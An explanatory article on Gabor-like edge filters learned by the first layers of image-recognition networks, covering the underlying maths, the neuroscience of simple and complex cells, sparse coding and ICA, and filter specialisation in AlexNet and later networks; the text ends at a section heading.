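# Gabor-like edge detectors in the first layer of vision networks, and how they are used to interpret deeper features

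## What a Gabor filter is and how a first convolutional layer uses it

Gabor-like edge detectors are small patterns of weights that image-recognition networks usually learn in their first layer when trained on photographs. Each pattern responds to a boundary between dark and light at one orientation, such as the upright side of a door frame. It resembles a Gabor function, which is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, so that it fades out away from the center. The patterns form while the network is being trained for another task, most often naming the object in a picture. They look much like the response patterns of simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex of mammals.

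Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, have used these detectors as a starting point. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described it as widely accepted that first layers learn Gabor filters, and asked whether it would be so surprising if later layers also formed the same features across networks. They acknowledged considerable scepticism about deeper units that supposedly detect ears or faces. How well the comparison holds for deeper layers depends on what an edge detector computes and why its weights are so easy to read, both of which a reader can work out by hand.

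### From pixels to channels

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. On the common 8-bit scale, 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three such grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue.

A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say seven by seven. To apply it at one place, the network lines it up with a patch of the picture of the same size, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch is bright under the positive weights and dark under the negative ones, so it measures how well the patch matches the filter. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation, and the results form a new grid that maps where in the picture the pattern occurs. This sliding calculation is convolution, and the distance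 between one stop and the next is the stride. (In mathematics, convolution also flips the filter first. Neural-network software generally skips that step, and so do the examples below.)

For a colour image, a filter has one slice of weights for each input channel, and the sum runs over all the slices. A seven-by-seven filter on red, green and blue therefore has 147 weights. A layer applies many filters to the same input, and each filter produces one output grid, also called a channel. Researchers also call an output channel a unit or a neuron, and they count it once even though its filter is applied at thousands of positions.

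A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image instead of giving every unit its own weight for every pixel. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes two problems with the alternative. A network with separate weights would perform just as well if the pixels of all its images were scrambled in the same way, because it makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. It would also have to learn to recognise a cat in the bottom-left corner separately from a cat in the top middle. A small shared filter avoids both problems, and an edge detector learned once works everywhere in the image.

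The receptive field of a unit is the region of the original picture that can affect its output at one position. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. In later layers it is larger, because each input itself depends on a patch of the picture. The term comes from neuroscience, where it means the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can make a cell respond (Mély and Serre, 2016, *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*).

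Two steps follow the weighted sum. The network adds a bias, a constant that it learns for each filter, and then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In full, for weights w, pixel values p and bias b:

output = max(0, b + Σ w·p)

Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution, so extra layers would add nothing. Mély and Serre also describe the standard model of a neuron in the primary visual cortex as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, for which rectification is a popular choice.

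### The Gabor function

Dennis Gabor introduced the function in 1946 for one-dimensional signals, and Gösta Granlund later made it popular for image analysis, according to *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an online textbook on computer vision. In the two-dimensional version that Mély and Serre use, the weight at horizontal distance x and vertical distance y from the centre of the filter is

w(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

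where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine is the wave and the exponential is the envelope. Plotted as an image, the wave is a set of parallel light and dark stripes. The variable u measures distance across the stripes, and v measures distance along them.

The orientation θ rotates the whole pattern. At θ = 0, the wave varies from left to right, so the stripes are vertical and the filter responds to vertical edges. At 90 degrees, it responds to horizontal edges. The wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next. Short wavelengths respond to fine detail, and long ones to broad changes in brightness.

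The envelope width σ controls how far the pattern extends before it fades, and together with λ it determines how many stripes are visible. A wide envelope makes the filter selective for stripes of nearly one width but less precise about where they are; a narrow envelope does the reverse. Doubling σ halves the range of frequencies that pass. *Filter Banks* notes that the Gabor function achieves the best possible simultaneous precision in position and frequency.

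The aspect ratio γ sets how far the envelope stretches along the stripes. A value of 1 gives a round envelope, and 0.5 gives one twice as long as it is wide. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), a statistical study of image collections, gives most of its Gabor filters a γ of 0.5 and two to four visible oscillations, based on measurements in the early visual cortex. Other papers leave γ out. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (Morita and Okuno, 2026), for instance, uses round envelopes.

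The last parameter, the phase φ, shifts the wave sideways while the envelope stays in place. At φ = 0, called even phase, a crest of the wave sits at the centre and the weights are symmetric, so the filter responds best to a light bar on a dark background. At φ = −π/2, called odd phase, the wave crosses zero at the centre, with negative weights on one side and positive weights on the other, so the filter responds best to an edge. (Morita and Okuno subtract φ where Mély and Serre add it, so the same filter has phase +π/2 in their notation.) Shifting the wave by another half-cycle reverses the sign of every weight. Two filters that are negatives of each other form a reciprocal pair, one for dark-to-light edges and the other for light-to-dark.

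### A worked example with five pixels

Take a single row of five pixels, at positions −2 to 2, with envelope width 1, wavelength 4 and odd phase. The wave has the values 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The envelope at a distance of one pixel is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. The weights are therefore

0, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0

Only two of them are nonzero, so the response is 0.61 times the difference between the fourth pixel and the second. The results below use 0 for dark, 1 for light and no bias.

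| Input | Pixels | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-to-light step | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Reversed step | 1 1 1 0 0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Uniform light patch | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step moved one pixel left | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Step moved two pixels left | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step moved one pixel right | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step moved two pixels right | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

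The uniform patch gives zero at any brightness because the two weights cancel. The filter measures contrast, so a step from 0.4 to 0.7 yields 0.18, while the full step yields 0.61. A bias can act as a threshold. With a bias of −0.2, the full step still produces 0.41, but the faint one falls just below zero and disappears.

The reversed step produces a response of −0.61, which is as informative as the response to the original step, but the ReLU sets it to zero. The channel's output is then the same for a light-to-dark edge as for a blank wall. The reciprocal filter, with weights 0, 0.61, 0, −0.61, 0, recovers the missing edge. Morita and Okuno avoid the loss by splitting each filtered image into a positive and a negative signal before the network receives it.

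The filter slides across the image, so shifting an edge matters less than the table might suggest. Over a row of ten pixels with a step in the middle, the filter's six outputs are 0, 0, 0.61, 0.61, 0, 0. It responds to the edge at two positions, and with a stride of two it would still respond at one of them. At any single filter position, though, most edge locations produce an output of zero.

With a wider envelope (σ = 2) and the same wavelength, the weights over nine pixels are 0, 0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32, 0. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) uses this width and wavelength for the finest filters when it initialises a first layer made of adjustable Gabor functions. A centred dark-to-light step now gives 0.56. If the step moves two pixels in either direction, the sum becomes −0.32. The ReLU sets this to zero, but the reciprocal filter gives 0.32. So the second filter of a pair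 responds to reversed edges and also to the original edge at some of the positions that the first filter misses.

For comparison, even (cosine) phase with σ = 1 gives the weights −0.14, 0, 1, 0, −0.14. A single light pixel in the middle of a dark row produces 1, where the odd filter produces 0. The even filter's defect is that its weights add up to 0.73, so it also responds to a uniform light patch. According to *Filter Banks*, the weights of a cosine-phase filter sum to nearly zero only when the envelope is wide enough. At σ = 2, over a row of thirteen pixels, the sum drops to 0.04.

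A two-dimensional filter also responds to an edge's orientation. Suppose we stack five copies of the odd filter with σ = 1 to form a grid, and the envelope weakens the outer rows. With a round envelope, a vertical dark-to-light edge through the centre gives a total of 1.51. A horizontal edge gives exactly zero because every row covers a uniform strip. An edge at 45 degrees gives 0.97, or 65 percent of the maximum. An aspect ratio of 0.5 lengthens the filter and gives the outer rows more weight. The diagonal edge then reaches only 47 percent of the new maximum, so the longer filter is more selective for orientation.

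### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

Much of the work on how later layers build on edge detectors concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*) designed it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with the average pixel value subtracted, and it has 22 layers with weights. A ReLU follows every convolution. The table below names the first five layers. Its last column gives the width in pixels of the largest receptive field in each layer, calculated from the filter sizes and strides.

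| Layer | Filter size | Output grid | Channels | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |

Together these layers have 1,056 channels, and so 1,056 units. Max pooling shrinks the grid after conv2d0 and again after conv2d2. It keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods spaced two positions apart.

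The filters in conv2d1 are 1×1, so each covers a single position and cannot detect any spatial arrangement of its inputs. According to the textbook *Deep Learning*, a 1×1 filter has one weight for each input channel plus a bias. A unit in conv2d1 is thus a weighted mixture of the 64 first-layer channels at one position.

The layers mixed3a and mixed3b are Inception modules, which give the network its name. A module sends its input through several branches with filters of different sizes and stacks the results. In mixed3a, 64 channels come from 1×1 filters, 128 from 3×3 filters, 32 from 5×5 filters and 32 from a branch with max pooling. To save computation, the module uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels before it applies the larger filters. In mixed3a, for example, it reduces 192 channels to 16 before applying the 5×5 filters.

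### Why first-layer weights are pictures and deeper weights are not

A filter in conv2d0 has seven rows, seven columns and three slices, for red, green and blue. A tiny colour image has the same format, so software can display the filter as one after rescaling the weights to the range of pixel values. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers often print pictures of first-layer weights, and rarely those of any other layer, because first-layer weights connect directly to the colour channels.

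A picture of a first-layer filter's weights also shows the input to which the filter responds most strongly. This is because, among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the patch proportional to the weights produces the largest weighted sum. If the picture shows a dark stripe beside a light one, a reader can predict how the filter will respond and check the prediction with the arithmetic on the previous pages.

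The same holds for colour. If the three slices are alike, the filter responds to differences in brightness. Suppose instead the red slice holds the five-pixel weights from the example and the green slice holds their negatives. A step from black to white gives zero, and a step from pure green to pure red gives 1.21. This filter is a colour-contrast detector, the other common kind of first-layer filter, and its picture shows red next to green.

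Filters in conv2d2 can't be shown directly as colour images, because each has three rows, three columns and 64 slices, or 576 weights in all, and a screen has only three primary colours. As a quick remedy, Voss and colleagues suggest compressing the input channels mathematically to three and showing those as red, green and blue. The resulting images show orderly spatial structure, but they concede that the images reveal little about what the weights do in the larger network. The weights are also hard to interpret because the input channels, unlike red, green and blue, have no obvious meaning. A weight of 0.3 on channel 17 means that the unit responds more when channel 17 is active, which is uninformative until someone has found out what activates channel 17.

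Multiplying the weights of successive layers together expresses a deep unit directly in terms of pixels, but it leaves out the ReLU between layers, so the result can be misleading. Consider a unit that adds the outputs of the two reciprocal five-pixel filters with equal weight. It produces 0.61 for a dark-to-light or light-to-dark step and zero for a uniform patch, so it detects edges regardless of which side is dark. InceptionV1 has similar units, called complex Gabors, in conv2d1. If the weights are multiplied without the ReLU, the two filters cancel exactly and the resulting picture of the unit is blank. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, in mixed3b units that respond to object boundaries. They still use multiplied-out weights in many places, but warn that these are misleading wherever the nonlinear step is important.

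The alternative is to go one layer at a time, using three terms that Olah and colleagues defined for the purpose. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, responds to. Their formal definition is looser and covers any single number computed from the input. They reserve "meaningful feature" for one that tracks something a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve. A vertical dark-to-light edge is also a meaningful feature.

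A neuron family is a set of units in one layer that detect variations of the same feature, usually in different orientations or colours. The Gabor filters of conv2d0 are a family. The boundaries of a family depend at least partly on human judgement, but grouping units this way saves work because someone who understands one member largely understands the others.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Between two convolutional layers, one feature connects to another through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, or through a single weight if the later filter is 1×1. The two reciprocal filters and the unit that adds their outputs form about the simplest possible circuit, with three features and two weights, both equal to 1. A reader can learn nothing from those weights alone. Once the reader knows that they connect a dark-to-light detector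 and a light-to-dark detector to the same unit, the weights can be read as a short algorithm, "respond if either kind of edge is present". Olah and colleagues argue that the weights of much deeper units can be read in the same way if someone has first identified the features at both ends.

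## 1959–1997: edge detectors in the visual cortex and in the statistics of images

*Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) gave the first detailed description of the cells that first-layer filters resemble. Hubel and Wiesel had discovered these cells by accident the year before, while recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and playing the impulses over a loudspeaker. Round spots, which work well on retinal cells, had no effect on these neurons. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, one neuron then "went off like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projecting instrument. The neuron was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, rather than to the dot, as the shadow crossed the retina at one particular angle.

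### Simple and complex cells

The 1959 paper concentrates on 45 cells from 24 cats. The pair followed each cell for two to nine hours, shining a small spot of light at one place after another and marking where it raised or lowered the cell's firing rate. Retinal cells have round receptive fields, with an excitatory centre inside an inhibitory ring or the reverse. In the cortex, the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side. One cell had a vertical inhibitory strip, one degree of visual angle wide and four degrees long, with an excitatory area on either side. Light over the whole field usually had no effect, because excitation and inhibition cancelled. Another cell, with an excitatory strip between inhibitory flanks, fired strongly to a vertical slit of light. It did not fire to a horizontal slit, which crossed the strip but covered more of the flanks. A weighted sum with positive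 and negative weights behaves the same way.

A larger survey followed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 simple and 70 complex ones. A simple cell had to meet four conditions:

1. It has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions.
2. Light adds up within each region.
3. The two kinds of region oppose each other.
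4. A map made with small spots predicts the response to other shapes.

They mapped 116 of the simple cells in detail and studied the other 117 mainly with moving stimuli. Of the mapped cells, 78 had a narrow central strip with a flank on each side, 21 had a broad centre between two concentrated flanks, and 17 had only two regions. Cells with two regions responded best to an edge exactly on the boundary, so they correspond to Gabor filters of odd phase. A strip with equal flanks corresponds to even phase, and the 38 cells with unequal flanks fall in between. In this sample, cells that responded best to bars far outnumbered those that responded best to edges, although the whole group is usually called "edge detectors". The cells were also sensitive to orientation, and tilting a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply, whereas the round five-by-five filter of the previous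 section still gives 65 percent of its maximum at 45 degrees.

The responses of complex cells also depended on orientation, but hardly on position. One cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region 16 degrees across. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. Small spots of light often failed to excite complex cells, so Hubel and Wiesel had no map of the receptive field from which to predict responses to other shapes. They had to try one shape after another, and they warned that this can lead an experimenter to over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus is. Researchers can make the same mistake when they describe units in a deep network by the images that excite them.

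Later laboratories have used a quicker test to tell simple cells from complex ones. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, moved a striped pattern steadily across each cell's receptive field. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as the stripes pass, while a complex cell's stays fairly even, so the ratio of the fluctuation to the average firing rate distinguishes them.

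### The proposed wiring, and a machine built along the same lines

Signals from the retina reach the cortex through a relay, the lateral geniculate body, whose cells have round fields like those in the retina. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell receives input from several relay cells whose field centres lie along a straight line, so a slit of light along that line excites all of them. They proposed that a complex cell in turn receives input from simple cells that share an orientation but have slightly shifted fields, so an edge anywhere in the larger region excites at least one of them.

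The five-pixel edge filter illustrates the second step. Over a row of ten pixels with a dark-to-light edge in the middle, it responded with 0.61 at two of its six positions. A unit that adds up all six outputs produces 1.22, and it produces the same 1.22 if the edge moves one or two pixels either way. It produces zero for a light-to-dark edge, so its output depends on which side is dark but not on small shifts in the edge's position.

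A later account, the energy model, removes that distinction as well. It takes an even and an odd Gabor filter with the same envelope, squares both outputs and adds them. For stripes of the preferred wavelength λ, shifted by a distance d, the even filter's output is roughly proportional to cos(2πd/λ) and the odd filter's to sin(2πd/λ). The squares therefore add up to a constant whatever the shift, even a shift of half a wavelength, which swaps the light and dark stripes. The complex Gabor units in InceptionV1 are named after complex cells.

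The evidence for the wiring scheme Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 was indirect, because nobody could yet record from a cortical cell and all the cells feeding it. They called the scheme tentative and said it should not be taken literally. Two observations favoured it. The narrow strips in simple fields were about as wide as the centres of relay-cell fields. Cells with the same preferred orientation were also grouped in columns running down through the cortex, so the cells that would need to connect were close together.

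In 1970 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, extended the idea in a computer simulation. His network took line drawings as input and had six layers. The first was a grid of light sensors, and the second detected contrast with round receptive fields. The third responded to lines of a given orientation, like simple cells, and the fourth did so regardless of the line's exact position, like complex cells. The fifth responded when a line of that orientation was curved. The last gave an output roughly proportional to the curvature, whatever the line's orientation. Each element computed a weighted sum and passed on only the part above a threshold, which amounts to a ReLU.

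A unit can detect curvature if one orientation excites it at the centre of its field and the same orientation inhibits it towards the ends. Such a unit responds to a curve, whose orientation changes along its length, but is inhibited by a straight line. Fukushima's network showed that a few layers are enough to detect contrast, then lines, then curves. But Fukushima set the weights by hand, guided by the physiology, so the network is not evidence that training would lead to the same solution.

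### Why physiologists adopted the Gabor function

By the late 1970s, researchers could describe a simple cell by a map of its excitatory and inhibitory regions or by its tuning curve for spatial frequency, which showed how strongly it responded to different numbers of stripes per degree of visual angle. In 1980, Stjepan Marčelja pointed out that Gabor's elementary signals fit both descriptions. Their symmetric and antisymmetric versions matched the profiles measured perpendicular to the stripes, and their frequency content matched the tuning curves. Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop, in *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, worked out the mathematical limits that link a cell's field size to its tuning for frequency and orientation.

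The basic limit puts a number on the trade-off between precision in position and in frequency. If Δx is the spread of a filter's squared weights over position, and Δf the spread of its squared frequency content, both as standard deviations, then

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π) ≈ 0.08

A Gabor filter with envelope width σ has Δx = σ/√2 and Δf = 1/(2√2·πσ). At σ = 1 pixel these come to 0.71 pixels and 0.11 cycles per pixel. At σ = 2 they are 1.41 and 0.056. The product is 0.08 both times, the lowest value possible. (Strictly, an even and an odd filter have to count together as one complex-valued function to reach the minimum. A single one comes close if its envelope is wide enough to hold a few stripes.)

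John Daugman extended the argument to two dimensions in 1985, with two coordinates for position and two for frequency. The product of the four spreads has a minimum of 1/(16π²), which two-dimensional Gabor filters reach. Lengthening a filter therefore sharpens its orientation tuning but makes it less precise about where along the edge the stimulus lies. Daugman presented evidence that real simple cells fit this family. But Gabor filters reach the minimum whether they are long or round, coarse or fine, so the limit explains why a Gabor shape might be useful but not why a brain should have any particular assortment of them.

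One measurement went against the Gabor model. *The uncertainty principal in vision* reports a product of 1.2 between field size and frequency bandwidth in cat cortex, and attributes it to waves that stop abruptly instead of fading out. A wave behind a sharp-edged window does have a product of about 1.2 if one measures its bandwidth at half height, while a Gabor filter has a product of 0.88 if one measures both its size and its bandwidth at half height. But a Gabor filter's envelope has no definite border, and its product also becomes 1.2 if one takes the field to end where sensitivity has fallen to 28 percent of the peak. A single product is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the envelope, and mapping the whole field is a better test.

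In 1987, Judson Jones and Larry Palmer measured the two-dimensional receptive fields of simple cells in the cat with small spots of light and fitted a Gabor function to each by least squares. They saw no structure in what the fit left over and could not distinguish it statistically from noise. They then separately fitted the cells' responses to striped patterns. Most of the parameters from the two kinds of experiment agreed closely, which supported the assumption that simple cells add up light linearly. They concluded that the Gabor function describes most spatial aspects of simple cells reasonably accurately.

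Ringach repeated the analysis in macaque monkeys, whose receptive fields are much smaller. An eye movement of two minutes of arc (a thirtieth of a degree) would shift the estimated phase of a typical cell by 48 degrees, so Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes or the estimates looked unstable. Gabor functions again described the remaining 70 cells well. However, the function has eight adjustable parameters here, and with only two or three stripes visible it looks much like some of the alternatives. One of these, the derivative of a bell-shaped curve, is still used alongside the Gabor function to model simple cells, as in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*.

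### Deriving the filters from photographs

The precision argument applies to any image, including random noise. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, argued that a code for an animal should be judged on the images the animal is likely to see, which contain trees, rocks and bushes. In such scenes, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, with occasional sharp changes. Field found that Gabor-like filters tuned roughly like simple cells could convey most of the information in a few strong responses, with the rest near zero. Horace Barlow had already proposed this kind of code, in which a few active, independent elements represent each scene.

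Bruno Olshausen and Field turned the observation around in 1996. They specified only that the code should be accurate and sparse, and let a computer find the filters. Their model describes an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φ, with coefficients a, and minimises

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error over all the pixels. The second penalises active coefficients, where S can be the absolute value |a|, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. This penalty favours sparse codes. For example, the squares of the coefficients add up to about 1 for both the pair 1 and 0 and the pair 0.71 and 0.71, but the absolute values add up to 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns fixed and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Sparse autoencoders,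 which researchers later used to re-examine curve detectors, apply a related objective to a network's activations.

The training data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, filtered to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. The 192 patterns began as random noise. After training, most were localised, oriented stripes at various scales, much like Gabor functions.

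Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result in 1997 with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent of each other. They used about 17,500 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their method passes each output through an S-shaped function g and chooses the matrix of filters W to make the results carry as much information as possible, which means maximising

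log |det W| + Σ E[log g′(wᵢ·x)]

where E is the average over patches x. The first term falls without limit if two filters become copies of each other, so it keeps them distinct. The second is highest when outputs are near zero, and for the usual logistic g it falls off approximately as −|wᵢ·x|, much like the penalty in sparse coding. Most of the resulting filters were edge detectors.

As Ringach explains, ICA normally has exactly as many patterns as pixels and reconstructs the patch without error, so inverting the matrix of patterns gives the filters. Sparse coding can have more patterns than pixels, in which case many sets of coefficients describe the same patch about equally well, and the program has to search for the sparsest. No fixed filter can reproduce the results of that search exactly, so Olshausen mapped the model's units as a physiologist would, by presenting stimuli and recording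 responses, to compare them with real cells.

### Why principal components are waves

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, does not produce edge detectors from the same data. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) applied PCA and ICA to ImageNet patches. ICA produced localised Gabor-like filters, while PCA produced waves that extended across the whole patch.

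PCA picks the weights w, of fixed length, for which the average of (w·x)² is largest, so it depends only on how pixels vary together in pairs. In photographs, an object can appear almost anywhere. The covariance of two pixels therefore depends on their separation and hardly at all on where the pair lies. Take a long row of pixels in which each has variance 1, covariance c with its two neighbours and none with the others. Multiplying the wave cos(2πfx) by this table of covariances gives

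cos(2πfx) + c·cos(2πf(x+1)) + c·cos(2πf(x−1)) = (1 + 2c·cos 2πf) · cos(2πfx)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, which is the defining property of a principal component. The argument works for any covariance that depends only on separation, apart from complications at the patch borders. When c is positive, the constant is largest for coarse waves, so PCA lists them before finer ones.

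These covariances do not capture edges, which are places where many waves of different frequencies line up. Shifting each wave by a random amount turns the picture into cloudy noise but leaves its covariances, and therefore the result of PCA, unchanged.

ICA usually starts by whitening the data, which makes the variance equal in every direction, so PCA's criterion, variance, no longer distinguishes them. It then finds the directions in which the outputs deviate most from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. One measure of this deviation is excess kurtosis, which for outputs with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a filter outputs 0 on 90 percent of patches and ±3.16 on the rest. Its variance is also 1, but its average fourth power is 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7. An edge filter applied to photographs behaves roughly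 like this, with small outputs on sky or walls and large ones at outlines. A wave that covers the whole patch responds to many parts of the image at once, and its outputs are closer to Gaussian.

### Where the models and the cells disagree

These filters resemble simple cells only approximately. Ringach compared the macaque cells with filters from later versions of sparse coding and ICA, measuring the width of each envelope in wave cycles. The five-pixel filter from the previous section has a width of 0.25 cycles, and its wider version 0.5. Sparse coding and ICA both produced filters with more stripes than the cells had. The ICA filters were also nearly identical apart from position, rotation and size, whereas the cells varied a good deal. Many of the cells had blob-like fields with little preference for orientation, and neither method produced many filters of this kind.

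Phase is another difficulty. Studies in the cat, including that of Jones and Palmer, had found all phases about equally common, but the macaque cells clustered around even and odd phase. Sparse coding matched part of this pattern, since its filters tended towards odd phase, as did the sharply tuned macaque cells. Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories over these discrepancies, because the predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, filtering and algorithm. That flexibility also makes a rough match weaker evidence for either theory.

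Predictions that assume a neuron responds linearly often fail, especially for natural scenes. They leave out nonlinear effects, such as the threshold that a neuron's summed input must pass before it fires.

### What could be expected of trained networks

Two different objectives had now produced oriented, localised filters from photographs, without labels and without anyone specifying an edge. It was reasonable to suspect that other methods of learning from photographs would produce them too. But a classifier might not, because it only has to name the object. Its objective doesn't require a faithful reconstruction and usually doesn't reward sparse or independent outputs. In 2025, Ricci and colleagues still listed how these filters arise during the training of a deep network as a key question for theory.

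The models also could not reproduce some features of trained first layers. The 1996 and 1997 experiments used greyscale images, so they could not have produced colour-contrast detectors. The models' coefficients could be negative, so one filter could represent both a dark-to-light edge and its reverse, whereas a network with ReLUs needs two filters with opposite signs. Both models also had only one layer of filters, so they could not learn to combine edges into curves.

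## 2012–2015: the first layers of trained networks and why the finding was accepted

Several networks had learned edge filters before 2012. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) cites two that learned Gabor-like filters. Lee and colleagues (2009) trained a convolutional deep belief network, which uses stacked convolutional layers to learn, without labels, which images are probable. Le and colleagues (2011) trained a variant of ICA that penalises reconstruction errors and can therefore have more filters than pixels. Neither model was a classifier, so it was still unclear whether a classifier would learn such filters too.

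### AlexNet's 96 filters

The best-known example is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The competition counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a network's five best guesses. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports that a combination of five AlexNets was wrong on 16.4 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the best entry without a convolutional network. This success is a large part of why so many researchers looked at AlexNet's weights.

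The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels with three colour slices, so each filter has 363 weights. Each filter moves across the image with a stride of four and produces a 55 by 55 output grid. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them only to make the category labels more accurate. When Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed the trained filters as small colour pictures, many were grey stripes and edges of various orientations and widths, and others were soft patches of colour. Papers from this period call the coloured ones "colour blobs", a loose term that includes the colour-contrast detectors described earlier. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, a later study of AlexNet, found that the colour-responsive units in the first layer were broadly tuned to two directions in colour space.

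### Edges on one processor, colours on the other

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. Second-layer filters received input only from first-layer filters on the same processor, and the two halves first exchanged information in the third layer. After training, one processor held black-and-white Gabor filters and the other held colour detectors that respond to broad, low-frequency patterns, although nobody had assigned these roles.

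In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They suspect that a feedback loop causes it. If one half happens to start with slightly more colour-sensitive filters, its second layer can build more useful colour features, and training then adjusts the first-layer filters to supply better colour signals. The other half would come to specialise in edges in the same way.

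They also looked for the same division in InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers aren't split into branches. They applied a standard matrix decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between these layers to find the main patterns in which filters connect to which units. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to separate high frequencies from low. So colour and black-and-white filters tend to feed different units even without branches. If this is right, a network with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. The group built one with four. Two of its branches specialised in colour, one at low and the other at middle frequencies. The other two were wholly or mostly black-and-white, and they divided the middle and high frequencies between them.

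The division is less regular when measured filter by filter. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 networks with two streams that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. To score a filter for colour, Tamura computed the correlation between each pair of its red, green and blue slices and took the lowest value r:

colour index = 0.5 − 0.5r

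A filter with three identical slices has a colour index of 0. The red-green filter from the first section, whose green slice is the negative of its red one, has an index of 1. The two streams differed significantly in colour index in 12 of the 16 networks and in orientation selectivity in 10. They differed in colour, orientation and preferred frequency together in only eight. Some of this variation may come from the training settings, which also varied. Tamura's streams also stay separate for longer than AlexNet's. Networks with a sharper division were no more accurate than the others.

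A follow-up, *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream* (Tamura, 2025), used much smaller groups. Tamura trained 16 networks from different random starts, each with a first layer of 32 streams containing two filters each. Each second-layer filter takes input from only two of the streams. All the first-layer filters receive the same image, and nothing in the design forces the two in a stream to be alike. In one stream, however, both filters preferred nearly vertical edges, with orientations half a degree apart. Their phases differed by 154 degrees, so they were close to a reciprocal pair, and their responses to 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.62.

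Filters in the same stream generally resembled each other more than filters in distant streams. Similarity depended on distance in all 16 networks for the strength of orientation and colour tuning, in 11 for preferred orientation, and in eight for preferred hue. In 15 of the 16 networks, however, two filters from the same stream were no closer in phase than two from different streams.

Tamura then deleted one stream at a time. One network had the right category among its five best guesses for 44.9 percent of images, and a single deletion lowered this to between 35.3 and 43.9 percent. Accuracy tended to fall more when the two deleted filters were about equally selective for orientation, or about equally selective for colour, but the correlations were weak, averaging 0.27 and 0.34. It made no difference whether the two filters preferred the same orientation or hue. The experiment thus supports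 the broad grouping of edge and colour filters, but gives no evidence that the finer grouping by preferred orientation helps with classification. These networks were less accurate than AlexNet, and Tamura warns against extending the result to other types of network.

### Zeiler and Fergus repair a first layer

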